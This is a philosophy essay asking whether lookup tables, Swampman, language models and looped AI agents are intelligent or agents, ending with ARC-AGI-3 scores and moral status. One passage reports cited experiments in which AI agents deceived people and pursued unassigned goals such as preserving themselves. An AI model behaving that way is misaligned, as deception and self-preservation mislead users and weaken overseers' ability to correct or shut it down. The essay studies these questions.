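Block's remark about the programmers sounds like Lovelace's objection, but he denied that it applies to every computer. He argued that if engineers give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence is its own, just as a child's intelligence is hers even if her parents worked hard to produce it. Unlike the lookup table's programmers, these engineers have not worked out the machine's answers.

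Block illustrated borrowed performance with a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once. The player copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, copies the second's reply in his game against the first, and so on. He plays brilliantly in both games, but only because he is relaying the grandmasters' moves to each other.

The machine is unintelligent because it only matches and retrieves, not because its replies came from somebody else, as this example suggests. Block adds in a footnote that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, even though nobody would have thought of its puns. The programmers' work only explains why the machine's replies look clever.

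Block's argument therefore needs an account of which processes are good enough, and he admits that he has little to offer beyond saying that the machine's processing lacks "richness", which may have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a more precise condition: an intelligent system must reply sensibly without the storage or computation it needs exploding as the task gets longer. Block answered that this condition is ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion, a version of his machine might meet the condition in short tests. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might fail too, because their brains may use methods that only work for problems of limited size.

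He also imagined a computer that predicts a philosopher's replies by calculating the path of every particle in her body. It stores no replies and could run for years, but Block thought it arguably isn't doing philosophy, only calculating paths. This case is much less convincing than the table because the calculation would have to reproduce every step by which her brain reaches a conclusion, and people who think reasoning consists of those steps will say the computer reasons.

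### Three replies to Block

One reply is that the machine can't exist. Block accepted that it may be physically impossible, but thought this didn't matter because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

The lookup table's impossibility matters more when people are judging whether a real system is intelligent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that a lookup table needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Anything that fits in a room and converses well for an hour therefore isn't Block's machine. According to McDermott, the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defend Turing similarly. On their reading, Turing claimed only that a machine that did well in his game would in fact think, not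 that this would be true in every conceivable world.

A measure of intelligence can also account for the table's size. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* divides the logarithm of the number of cases a system handles by the number of bits it stores. A table with 1,000 entries of 10 bits each scores about 0.001. One with a million entries scores about 0.000002, so a table scores lower the more cases it handles. A short program that computes its replies can handle far more cases with the same storage. *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) draws a similar contrast between uncompressed lookup and compact generation.

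Block's table is not intelligent under Chollet's definition either, because it holds every solution from the start and has nothing left to learn. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't depend on how an agent works inside, so an enormous table of good actions could score very highly.

Another reply is that Block's verdict is only an intuition, and nobody should trust intuitions about an object larger than the universe. McDermott thinks people picture a clerk looking up answers and notice that the clerk understands nothing. But the clerk is only one part of the system, and people don't judge whether a brain understands English by asking whether a single nerve cell does.

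McDermott also describes how to turn an intelligent program into Block's table. He assumes that someone could write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and converses as she would:

1. The program repeats a cycle in which it reads a sentence, thinks, replies and updates its memory.
2. The test lasts an hour, so the cycle repeats a limited number of times. An automatic procedure replaces it with separate instructions for each turn. Compilers, the programs that prepare software to run, routinely make smaller changes of this kind to save time.
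3. The procedure continues until there is a separate branch for every possible series of inputs, with the reply at the end of each branch.

The final program is equivalent to the table, and every version along the way gives the same replies. McDermott sees no plausible point at which the intelligence would have disappeared, so he concludes that if the original program had a mind, the table may have one too.

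But the thinking may have happened earlier. To put a reply at the end of a branch, the procedure has to work out what Aunt Bertha would say there, which takes the same reasoning the original program would have done during the interview. Each step moves some of that reasoning from the interview to the preparation, so the table can lose its intelligence gradually. McDermott accepts something very similar about tables that people write. If actors imagined all of Aunt Bertha's replies in advance, he argues, the judge would really be talking to the actors, however long the delay. A table compiled from a program seems to be a recording as well.

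In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but thinks its linguistic behaviour shows this, so there is no need to appeal to its inner processes.

The most useful reply for judging real machines is that a system that can handle new inputs isn't a lookup table. Block's machine never receives a new input during its hour-long test, because the programmers have anticipated everything. If someone types a word the programmers left out, the machine has no reply. So it can't solve new problems, even though no interrogator who follows the rules could discover this.

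### Are trained networks lookup tables?

Critics of language models sometimes compare them to Block's machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) treat the comparison as a null hypothesis, the mundane explanation that researchers should try to rule out first. This is reasonable because the training text contains a vast number of questions with their answers, so a model may answer an exam question correctly by recalling an answer it has already seen.

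Neural networks can memorise. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned random labels for millions of examples. No rule connects random labels to the examples, so a network can get them right only by remembering them. Newspapers have also documented language models reproducing long passages of their articles word for word.

These findings show that networks can memorise, but not that they do nothing else. Millière and Buckner report that the largest version of Llama 2, a model from Meta, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Even if every token were a whole word, the text would contain only about 100 billion sentences of 20 words. Block cites an estimate of about $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of that length. The training text can therefore include at most about one in $10^{19}$ of them, and the model has far too few weights to store a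 reply to each of the rest. So it isn't retrieving a prepared reply when it responds to an unfamiliar sentence.

Even if the model finds the most similar sentence it has seen and adapts what followed, as a critic might suggest, it still has to determine which similarities matter. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words but call for different replies. A system that handles such differences correctly across many unfamiliar sentences is doing the kind of work that Blockhead's programmers did for it.

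Millière and Buckner conclude that language models of GPT-4's generation are more than Blockheads, because they can flexibly blend patterns from their training text into new outputs. A network can also fall between memorising and fully generalising. Bencomo and colleagues' networks, for example, handled familiar divisors but not new ones.

Correct answers alone don't reveal how a network found them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, therefore asks whether models use internal representations or only a kind of table lookup with some randomness. For him, an internal state represents something if four conditions hold:

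- The state carries information about the thing.
- The system can use that information.
- Using it lets the system behave reliably when circumstances change slightly.
- The state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

A street map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone navigates by it, but not when she uses it to soak up spilled milk. Researchers can check a network by altering one of its internal states and seeing whether its behaviour changes as they would expect from the state's supposed content. Yetman argues that representations drive language models at least some of the time, but he doesn't claim that the models therefore think or understand.

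A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer to 13 × 12, but a child who has learned the method can work it out. The same child probably remembers 7 × 8 without calculating. People and networks both recall some answers and work out others, so it makes more sense to ask how a system produced a particular answer than whether the whole system is a lookup table.

### A man with no past

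In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined the reverse of Block's machine. He is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him, made of different molecules. The copy, Swampman, leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference.

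Davidson thought there was a difference between himself and Swampman. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. The sound "house" doesn't mean house when Swampman makes it, because he didn't learn it in connection with houses. Davidson couldn't see how Swampman could mean anything by his words or have any thoughts.

This conclusion relies on the view that a thought's causes partly determine what it is about. Suppose that identical twins grow up in different towns, and that each has a teacher called Mrs Green. The two teachers look and sound the same. When the twins think about Mrs Green, they think about different women, even if their brains are in exactly the same state, because each twin's history determines which woman she has in mind. Swampman has no history to determine what his thoughts are about.

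Davidson did not think that an accidental or artificial origin permanently ruled out thought. Once Swampman has dealt with houses and people for a while, his words can start to be about them.

Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, had described a similar accidental double in 1984, but she focused more on its lack of ancestors. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan argues that an organ has a purpose only because of what it did for earlier members of the species. Just as an organ that focuses light isn't an eye unless it has a purpose, brain activity without a purpose isn't thinking. Nothing determines whether Swampman is using his brain correctly, so she concludes that his apparent thoughts are neither true nor false, and that he doesn't think at all. On this view, a few weeks in Davidson's house wouldn't enable him to think, because they wouldn't give him an evolutionary past.

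Millikan objects that Swampman's tendency to respond to Davidson's wife doesn't show that he is thinking of her, because whom he would respond to depends on which circumstances count. He would also respond to her sister if he took her for Davidson's wife in the garden, and he wouldn't respond to the wife in a good disguise. Davidson would be making a mistake in both cases, because he learned to recognise one particular woman. Swampman has the same tendencies but no such history to make some of his responses right and others wrong.

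Fred Dretske also tied the mind to history, but emphasised what an individual has learned. A young jay eats a monarch butterfly, is sick, and afterwards leaves monarchs alone. A brain state that indicates the presence of a monarch now makes the jay turn away, and learning gave the state this role because of what it indicates. For Dretske, this is how an animal comes to act for a reason. Swampman's brain states cause the same movements as Davidson's, but they didn't acquire their roles through learning, so he has no reasons for what he does. On Dretske's theory, a bird that avoided monarchs purely by instinct wouldn't be doing so for a reason of its own either, whereas Millikan counts evolution as a source of purpose.

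### The same problems, but perhaps not the same thoughts

Whatever Swampman lacks doesn't affect what he can do. If someone gives him a broken bicycle, his brain goes through the same steps as Davidson's would have, and his hands make the same repairs. The bicycle then works, even if Millikan could say that Swampman hasn't really solved a problem because his brain has no purpose that the repair fulfils. He could also have repaired a kind of bicycle that Davidson had never seen. If intelligence is a capacity to solve problems, Swampman is intelligent from his first moment.

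Davidson's own qualification helps to separate this capacity from thoughts about particular things. Suppose that Swampman arrives on Monday and has dealt with enough houses by the end of the month to mean something by "house". He could repair the bicycle just as well on Monday as at the end of the month, so he has gained something other than the ability to solve problems.

Some philosophers think that Swampman may have thoughts of a general kind even on Monday. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes Joe Levine's suggestion that Swampman might think about a watery substance even if he couldn't think about water itself, but rejects Levine's argument for it. If the suggestion is right, lacking a history would rule out fewer of Swampman's thoughts than Davidson believed.

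Millikan argues that the dispute is not just about words, because scientists can learn about people in general by studying a few of them, while Swampman resembles people only by accident. She adds that he is neither quick nor slow mentally, since those words compare someone with the rest of his species. That is a good reason not to give him an IQ, but we could still find out whether he can repair bicycles.

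Like Block's machine, Swampman may be physically impossible. Biologists told Millikan that large molecules such as haemoglobin don't form when their parts are thrown together. Physical impossibility matters little for a test of what "intelligence" and "thought" mean. But people have no experience of accidental duplicates, so their intuitions about Swampman are hardly more reliable than their intuitions about Block's table.

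### When an ability is borrowed

Block's accidental table makes it possible to vary source and process separately:

| Origin | Retrieves stored replies | Works out its replies |
|---|---|---|
| People made it | Block's machine: not intelligent | A machine built to learn: intelligent, according to Block |
| It arose by chance | The accidental table: not intelligent, according to Block | Swampman: able to solve problems, though it is disputed whether he thinks |

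In both rows, changing how the system produces its responses changes whether it counts as intelligent. With a different origin, the lookup table would still be unintelligent, and a system that works things out could still solve problems. Origin may still affect what a system's thoughts are about.

People who say that a trained network's abilities are borrowed usually have something like Block's machine in mind. The description is fair when the network repeats an answer someone else worked out, like a student reciting an answer key, but it fits badly when the network solves a problem nobody had solved for it. People supplied the examples it learned from, as teachers do for a child, but the answer didn't exist until the network produced it. McDermott makes the same point about game programs, which can find forced wins that their programmers could never have seen. Such a win can't be a copy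 of something in the programmer's mind.

Swampman also shows that an ability isn't borrowed just because its owner did nothing to earn it. He never practised or studied, and he didn't choose any part of his makeup, but his skill with bicycles couldn't belong to anyone else. Earning an ability through one's own efforts is therefore not part of having it. Those efforts may still be an enabling cause in real people, since their brains don't form by chance.

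Someone who finds Davidson, Millikan or Dretske more persuasive may insist that a mind needs the right kind of history. Unlike Swampman, trained networks have a history that would count in their favour. Training kept the weights that led to good predictions and changed those that didn't, which is at least roughly the kind of past that Millikan and Dretske require.

Davidson's requirement is harder for some networks to meet. A model trained only on text has processed the word "house" millions of times without ever encountering a house. That is a reason to doubt whether it means what people mean by the word, and it would still be one if the model had written all its own code.

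## Language models: intelligent without agency?

A trained network can have abilities of its own without being an agent. Philosophers disagree about whether language models are intelligent, whether they are agents, and whether one depends on the other. Some of the disagreement arises because people use the same name for a model that answers a question and stops, and for a program that runs the model repeatedly to complete a task using tools.

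### One question, one answer

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, explain what happens when someone types a question, using GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, as their main example:

1. Software splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 and replaces each one with a list of 12,288 numbers.
2. The network transforms these lists in 96 successive stages. Each stage mixes in information from other tokens, so the numbers for "bank" change depending on whether "river" or "money" is nearby.
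3. The network produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities.
4. A random draw, weighted by those probabilities, picks one token.
5. Software adds this token to the text, and the process starts again with the longer text. It ends when the draw picks a token that means "stop" or the text reaches its maximum length.

The formula in the third step is

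$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. Suppose the text so far is "Elephants don't play" and only three tokens have scores worth counting: 5 for "chess", 3 for "football" and 2 for "cards". Their probabilities are then 84%, 11% and 4%.

The model's weights stay the same while it answers, so the growing text is its only record of what it has done. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which works in a similar way because they can use each intermediate result in the next step. The process still begins with somebody's prompt and ends with the reply. That alone is a poor reason to call a model unintelligent, since some patients without initiative play bridge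 well when asked.

### The same model in a loop

Engineers turn a model into what companies call an AI agent by adding memory, planning, checks on its own work, tools, and sometimes other models to work with. Suppose a user asks such a system to repair an online shop whose payment page has stopped working:

1. A program gives the model the task and a list of tools, such as one for reading files and one for running tests.
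2. The model writes a request to use a tool.
3. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text.
4. The model processes the result and writes its next request. If a repair fails the test, it can try another.
5. The program repeats these steps until the model reports that it has finished or it reaches a limit on time or cost.

The network does the same kind of calculation as before, but now its output changes what it receives next. Errors can also build up. If each of 50 steps has a 98% chance of being right and nothing corrects a mistake, the chance that all of them are right is 36%. Running tests along the way helps because it reveals mistakes while the system can still fix them.

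The two arrangements have quite different profiles on Chai and Railton's seven dimensions of agency:

| Capacity | Answering one question | Running in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The conversation | Also files, web pages and the results of its actions |
| Goal-directedness | Answers the question | Works on a task through many steps |
| Expectation | Predicts text, including descriptions of what an action would do | Can compare such predictions with results |
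| Decision-making | Selects words | Also selects tools and when to stop |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Within one reply | Makes a plan, checks progress and changes the plan |
| Learning | Only within the conversation | Can keep notes for later, but its weights usually stay fixed |
| Autonomy | Starts when prompted and stops after replying | Can run for hours, but someone else starts it |

A user usually still sets the end goal. The system forms sub-goals, such as finding a faulty file, but nobody expects it to choose a different end goal. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher at the 2026 symposium that Facal reports on, accepted that AI agents interact with their surroundings and adapt, but said that people assign them their goals.

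In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals that no operator had specified, such as preserving themselves. An assigned task therefore doesn't fully determine a system's goals. But a tendency left over from training could produce this behaviour, so the experiments don't show that the systems formed these goals themselves or could revise them.

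### Intelligence without agency

Four positions on language models differ as follows:

| Position | Are language models intelligent? | Are they agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Xabier Barandiaran | Yes, but the intelligence is collective | No |
| Luciano Floridi | Not as people are | Yes |
| Joyce Chai and Peter Railton | To some extent | To a degree that depends on the system |
| Anandi Hattiangadi | They behave in sophisticated ways but have no beliefs | No |

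Barandiaran, a philosopher at the University of the Basque Country, thinks an agent must be an individual that acts on its surroundings according to norms of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros use the example of a bacterium, and their argument goes from staying alive to having something at stake:

1. A bacterium makes its own parts. Its chemistry produces a membrane, and the membrane holds the chemistry together. The bacterium thereby separates itself from its surroundings, without anyone having to decide where it ends.
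2. It has to keep doing this, or it will fall apart.
3. Some things are therefore good or bad for the bacterium itself. Sugar keeps it going and poison damages it, whatever an observer thinks.
4. The bacterium changes its situation to suit these norms by swimming towards sugar. This counts as an action because it comes from the bacterium. If a current had carried it to the sugar, it would have benefited without acting, much as a hospital patient benefits from a nurse's care.

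People maintain habits and commitments as well as their bodies. A philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right is maintaining her identity as a philosopher.

Language models do badly by these standards. Engineers build and maintain them, and the hardware runs the same whether the output is a proof or nonsense. Engineers also defined the error that training reduced, and a wrong answer doesn't endanger the model. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often find its mistakes when someone asks, but never does so unprompted. That is out of date, since models that write out their reasoning now sometimes correct themselves partway through. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that running a model in a loop makes it more of a source of its own behaviour, but it still isn't an individual with its own norms.

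They nevertheless credit the models with a kind of intelligence, which they call "(collective) intelligence without agency" because it draws on what many people wrote. They describe ChatGPT as a library that talks. This comparison fits how ChatGPT supplies facts, but unlike a library, it can also solve some problems that none of its sources discusses.

Requiring an agent to maintain itself is weaker than requiring it to originate itself, which no agent can do. A bacterium gets its first membrane from the cell that divided to produce it, and only has to maintain itself from then on. So the regress that rules out self-origination does not apply to self-maintenance.

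A more serious objection is that agency may have little to do with self-maintenance. List (2025) proposes in *Can AI systems have free will?* that we ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to regard a system as pursuing goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. Suppose the system repairing the shop undoes a change that made things worse and then checks another file. The easiest way to predict its next step is to ask what would get the payment page working. Knowing that it has no metabolism doesn't improve the prediction. Barandiaran can answer that a useful explanation doesn't make the outcome matter to the system. He is probably right, but he then has to explain why pursuing a goal requires the outcome to matter to the system.

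Even the bacterium's agency is disputed. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, define agents as systems that "things can be up to", and require that an agent's behaviour reflect what it has learned and experienced as an individual. This rules out a bacterium, whose reaction to light depends on its species, but includes a cat that has taken to pushing things off tables. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't consider current language models agents, but they think a model that remembered its own past and could carry out experiments might become one without being alive.

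### Does cognition need life?

Barandiaran allows intelligence without life. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, don't allow even cognition without it. They continue the argument as follows:

1. An organism has to keep itself going, so it has goals of its own, beginning with survival.
2. Its surroundings have far more features than it could ever take into account.
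3. Which of them are relevant depends on the organism and its goals. To a paramecium, a single-celled creature, water is a syrup that it has to drill through. To a porpoise, the same water is thin and easily flows past.
4. An organism can't apply rules of reasoning until it has picked out what is relevant, and so turned a vague situation into a definite problem.
5. An algorithm never faces this task. It works in a "small world", where people have already defined every problem, and it wants nothing, so nothing can be relevant to it.
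6. Agency and cognition are therefore not forms of computation.

The fifth step is the weakest. Relevance depends on having a goal, but it isn't obvious that the goal has to be one's own. A taxi driver taking a passenger to the station sees that a closed bridge matters, although only the passenger wants to get to the station. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the driver wants the fare, but she works out which bridges matter from the destination, not from her wish for the fare.

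Language models also deal with vague problems. If someone asks a model to make an angry letter to a landlord more polite without weakening the complaint, it has to separate the insults from the facts about the broken boiler. Jaeger and colleagues write that algorithms can solve only problems that their rules encode in advance, "explicitly or implicitly". If training on text counts as implicit encoding, the claim becomes very hard to test, because any success could be attributed to the training. An organism's successes could likewise be attributed to what evolution built into it.

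Defenders of the argument can say that the model got its sense of relevance from people who did care about such letters. That may well be true, but the origin of an ability doesn't show that the model lacks it.

### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Floridi describes systems like ChatGPT as agents without intelligence. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) summarises three criteria for an artificial agent that he and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004. An agent interacts with its environment, works without direct outside control, and adapts by learning from experience. A language model run in a loop meets the first two criteria and, if it keeps notes, partly meets the third.

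One argument against calling language models intelligent is that AI can succeed at a task without the intelligence a person would need for it. Similarly, a dishwasher gets plates clean without understanding dirt.

Barandiaran and Almendros think Floridi's idea of agency is too broad, because an output is not yet an action. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown into it by the wind is not, even if the hand ends up in the same place. They also say he doesn't adequately explain what intelligence the models lack. The dishwasher comparison doesn't explain it either, because a dishwasher handles one problem, while a language model handles many, including some that nobody has given it before. List cites Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who expect that people will eventually regard today's most advanced models as the first examples of artificial general intelligence. Floridi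 may mean only that the models don't think as people do, in which case they could still be intelligent in the sense that they can solve a wide range of problems.

Floridi and Barandiaran reach opposite conclusions largely because they use "agency" differently. They could agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether to call it agency. If agency is the capacity to pursue goals by acting and adjusting to the results, a model that answers one question has very little of it and one that acts in a loop has a fair amount, so neither conclusion fits both cases.

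### Learning by acting

Chai and Railton consider agency central to how intelligence develops. An agent acts because it expects a certain result. If something else happens, the agent learns that its picture of the world was wrong, so every action is also an experiment. A robot vacuum cleaner that wanders around a room, for example, builds a map from what it bumps into.

They think evolution worked in a similar way. The earliest agents had to at least survive and reproduce. Acting let them learn, learning made them better at acting, and over time this cycle produced animals that could solve many kinds of problems. They also cite AlphaZero, which improved as its makers removed human input.

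The best counterexample is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its chemical building blocks, a problem biologists had worked on for decades. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil write that AlphaFold can do astonishing things but doesn't decide whether to predict protein shapes or how to learn to do so. Chai and Railton themselves note that people don't usually consider it an agent, since it only makes predictions.

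AlphaFold also reveals a gap in their argument. During training, it predicted a protein's shape, and a program compared the prediction with the known shape and used the error to adjust the network's weights. Its predictions were corrected this way thousands of times, although it never acted on a protein. An agent learns from the difference between what it expected and what it found, and a passive learner can get that difference from recorded data.

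Chai and Railton have two replies. One is that AlphaFold does only one kind of thing, and they are concerned with flexible intelligence. That is fair, but language models are much more flexible, and they acquire most of their knowledge by predicting text that others have chosen. The other reply is that somebody had to act to produce what these systems learn. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had worked out through years of laboratory experiments, and language models learn from text by people who had tried things and written down the results. So agency may have been necessary to produce the knowledge without being necessary in the system that learns it.

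Acting has a clearer advantage when nobody has recorded the answer. A model can predict from published papers that a new drug will lower blood pressure, but someone has to give patients the drug to find out whether it does. Acting also lets a learner choose which of its expectations to test. Chai and Railton's argument is therefore stronger for discovery than for skills that others have already documented.

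### Neither beliefs nor agency

Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, denies that language models are agents in any meaningful sense. In Facal's summary of her talk, she argues that agency involves beliefs, desires and intentions, and that the models have none. They are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in language, and their behaviour resembles an agent's only in the way an actor's tears resemble grief. She worries less about AI becoming an agent than about people treating it as one and trusting it too much.

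Calling language models statistical doesn't settle whether they have beliefs. List quotes Dennett's point that a person consists of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If mindless parts can form something with beliefs, describing a system's parts can't show that the system lacks them.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions two theories on which some AI systems might have beliefs. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. On this view, if the repair system opens the payment file first, tests it before anything else and reports it as the likely cause, it arguably believes that the fault is there. Representationalists look instead for an internal state that stands for the fact in question. Yetman's argument that internal representations sometimes drive language models gives this view some support, though some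 representations, such as a street map of Toronto, are not beliefs.

Hattiangadi needs a reason to reject both theories. If her reason is that the models aren't conscious or have no stake in the outcome, her argument depends on that rather than on the models being statistical. Desires are harder to find in the models than beliefs are, since the repair system's interest in the payment page seems to end when the task does.

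She also questions the assumption that more intelligence would automatically bring agency. AlphaFold is an example in her favor, because more accurate predictions wouldn't give it a goal to pursue. But intelligence can make agency easy to add. Once a model can write a sensible plan and judge whether a step has worked, a short program that feeds the model's output back to it turns it into a system that pursues tasks. Companies have strong reasons to write that program, so intelligence and agency may continue to appear together even though neither implies the other.

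### Scientist AI

Bengio and his colleagues want to build a highly intelligent system that has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they argue that companies are taking a serious risk by developing general agents, and propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. It would combine a world model, which produces theories to explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty.

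In simplified form, the probability of an answer would be an average over the theories:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_i P(\text{theory}_i)\; P(\text{answer} \mid \text{theory}_i)$$

Suppose the data make one theory of a disease 60% likely and another 40% likely, and a drug has a 90% chance of working under the first theory and a 20% chance under the second. The system would put the drug's chance of working at $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2$, or 62%. A system trained to please its users might instead have given the answer they hoped for.

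The proposed system could help researchers, including those who work on AI safety. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm, so that other software could block dangerous actions. The paper sets out a plan for Scientist AI and the reasons for it but doesn't report a finished system, so AlphaFold is still better evidence that hard problems can be solved without goals.

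Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, give another argument that intelligence may not require agency. They think researchers describe AI as agents partly out of habit, because people understand agents easily, and that intelligence might instead come from systems nobody would describe that way. They call language models with tools "agentic" because they give an impression of agency, but consider only living things fully "agential". Their case is also more a research programme than an established result.

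The main objection to Scientist AI is that science involves choosing what to investigate. Chai and Railton write, "Inquiry is a form of agency." A scientist with a hundred possible experiments and money for three has to decide which questions matter. If Scientist AI made that choice and acted on it, it would be an agent after all.

Bengio's team could have the system estimate how much each experiment would reduce its uncertainty and let a researcher pick one. This keeps the goal outside the machine only if the researcher really decides. If she always approves the first item on the list, the combination behaves much like a single agent whose goal is to reduce uncertainty. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe "self-driving laboratories" that already remove the researcher from the process. An AI system thinks up hypotheses, designs experiments for a robot to run and uses the results to form new hypotheses.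 A few lines of code could connect Scientist AI to such a robot. Whether Scientist AI stays free of agency would therefore depend on how people use it as well as on its design.

### A game without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* tests whether a player can work out the goal of a game, which is part of what people do in the other arrangements. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and the grid changes only when the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the difference between inside and outside. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

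The designers tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public. About ten people attempted each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The paper's report that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes. If a fairly efficient human player needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the system needs $a$, the level's score is roughly

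$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap for systems that beat the human figure. A system that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1 to 5, so a system that finishes the first three with twice the human number of actions scores $(1+2+3) \times 0.25 / 15$, or 10%. A low score can therefore mean slow progress as well as none.

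When the test came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 at 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 at 0.10%.

For its official scores, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gives every model the same short prompt and no special harness. A harness is software that manages a model's tools and its record of play, like the program in the repair example. The foundation wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who prepared it for these games.

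A harness can greatly raise a model's score. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, whose designers had worked with a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Much of the skill in the first game may therefore have come from the people who wrote the harness. But not all such help is specific to one game. The harness let the model run code to look up its earlier moves, much as people take notes when they play a difficult game.

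### Finding a goal and having one

The paper calls one of the four abilities it tests "goal-setting" and says that the player must use its own drive and clues in the game to decide what to aim for. But its standard prompt for models began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." This gave the model its end goal, so it only had to find out what counted as winning.

Doing this well is still an achievement, because the player has to notice which of 4,096 cells matter, guess what the game rewards and drop that guess if it is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues think an algorithm can't do these kinds of things, so a high score is evidence against their view. They could fairly reply that a grid with seven possible actions is a very small world, but the designers don't tell the model what is relevant in it.

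The human players received between $115 and $140 for a session and another $5 for every game they solved. A few abandoned the harder games and rushed through as many easy ones as they could. The researchers thought these people had misunderstood the payments and excluded their sessions. Excluding them was reasonable for measuring skill, but it meant the test left out players who seemed to be pursuing a different goal from the one the designers intended.

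To test whether a system has its own goals, researchers would have to leave out the instruction to win. They could give it a game with no stated aim and see whether it settled on one, kept to it when something got in the way, and later gave it up for a reason. The aim might come from the system's training, but that wouldn't disqualify it, since a toddler's curiosity comes from her genes. The important question would be whether the system could revise the aim. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 can't show this, because a system gets one by pursuing the assigned goal to the end.

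### Agency and moral status

Whether AI systems are agents also affects how people should treat them. At the symposium that Facal describes, Sebo linked levels of agency to moral status, which a being has if its interests count for its own sake. Minimal agency is goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some ability to adapt independently. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the capacity to reflect on and revise them.

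Sebo thinks minimal agency may be enough to describe a wide range of living things, but he links moral status and responsibility more closely to the two higher levels. The repair system arguably has minimal agency. Hattiangadi and List disagree about whether it has intentional agency, and on Sebo's view the answer could affect its moral status and responsibility. Performance on ARC-AGI-3 won't resolve their dispute, because Hattiangadi already accepts that a system can behave like an agent but denies that this makes it one.
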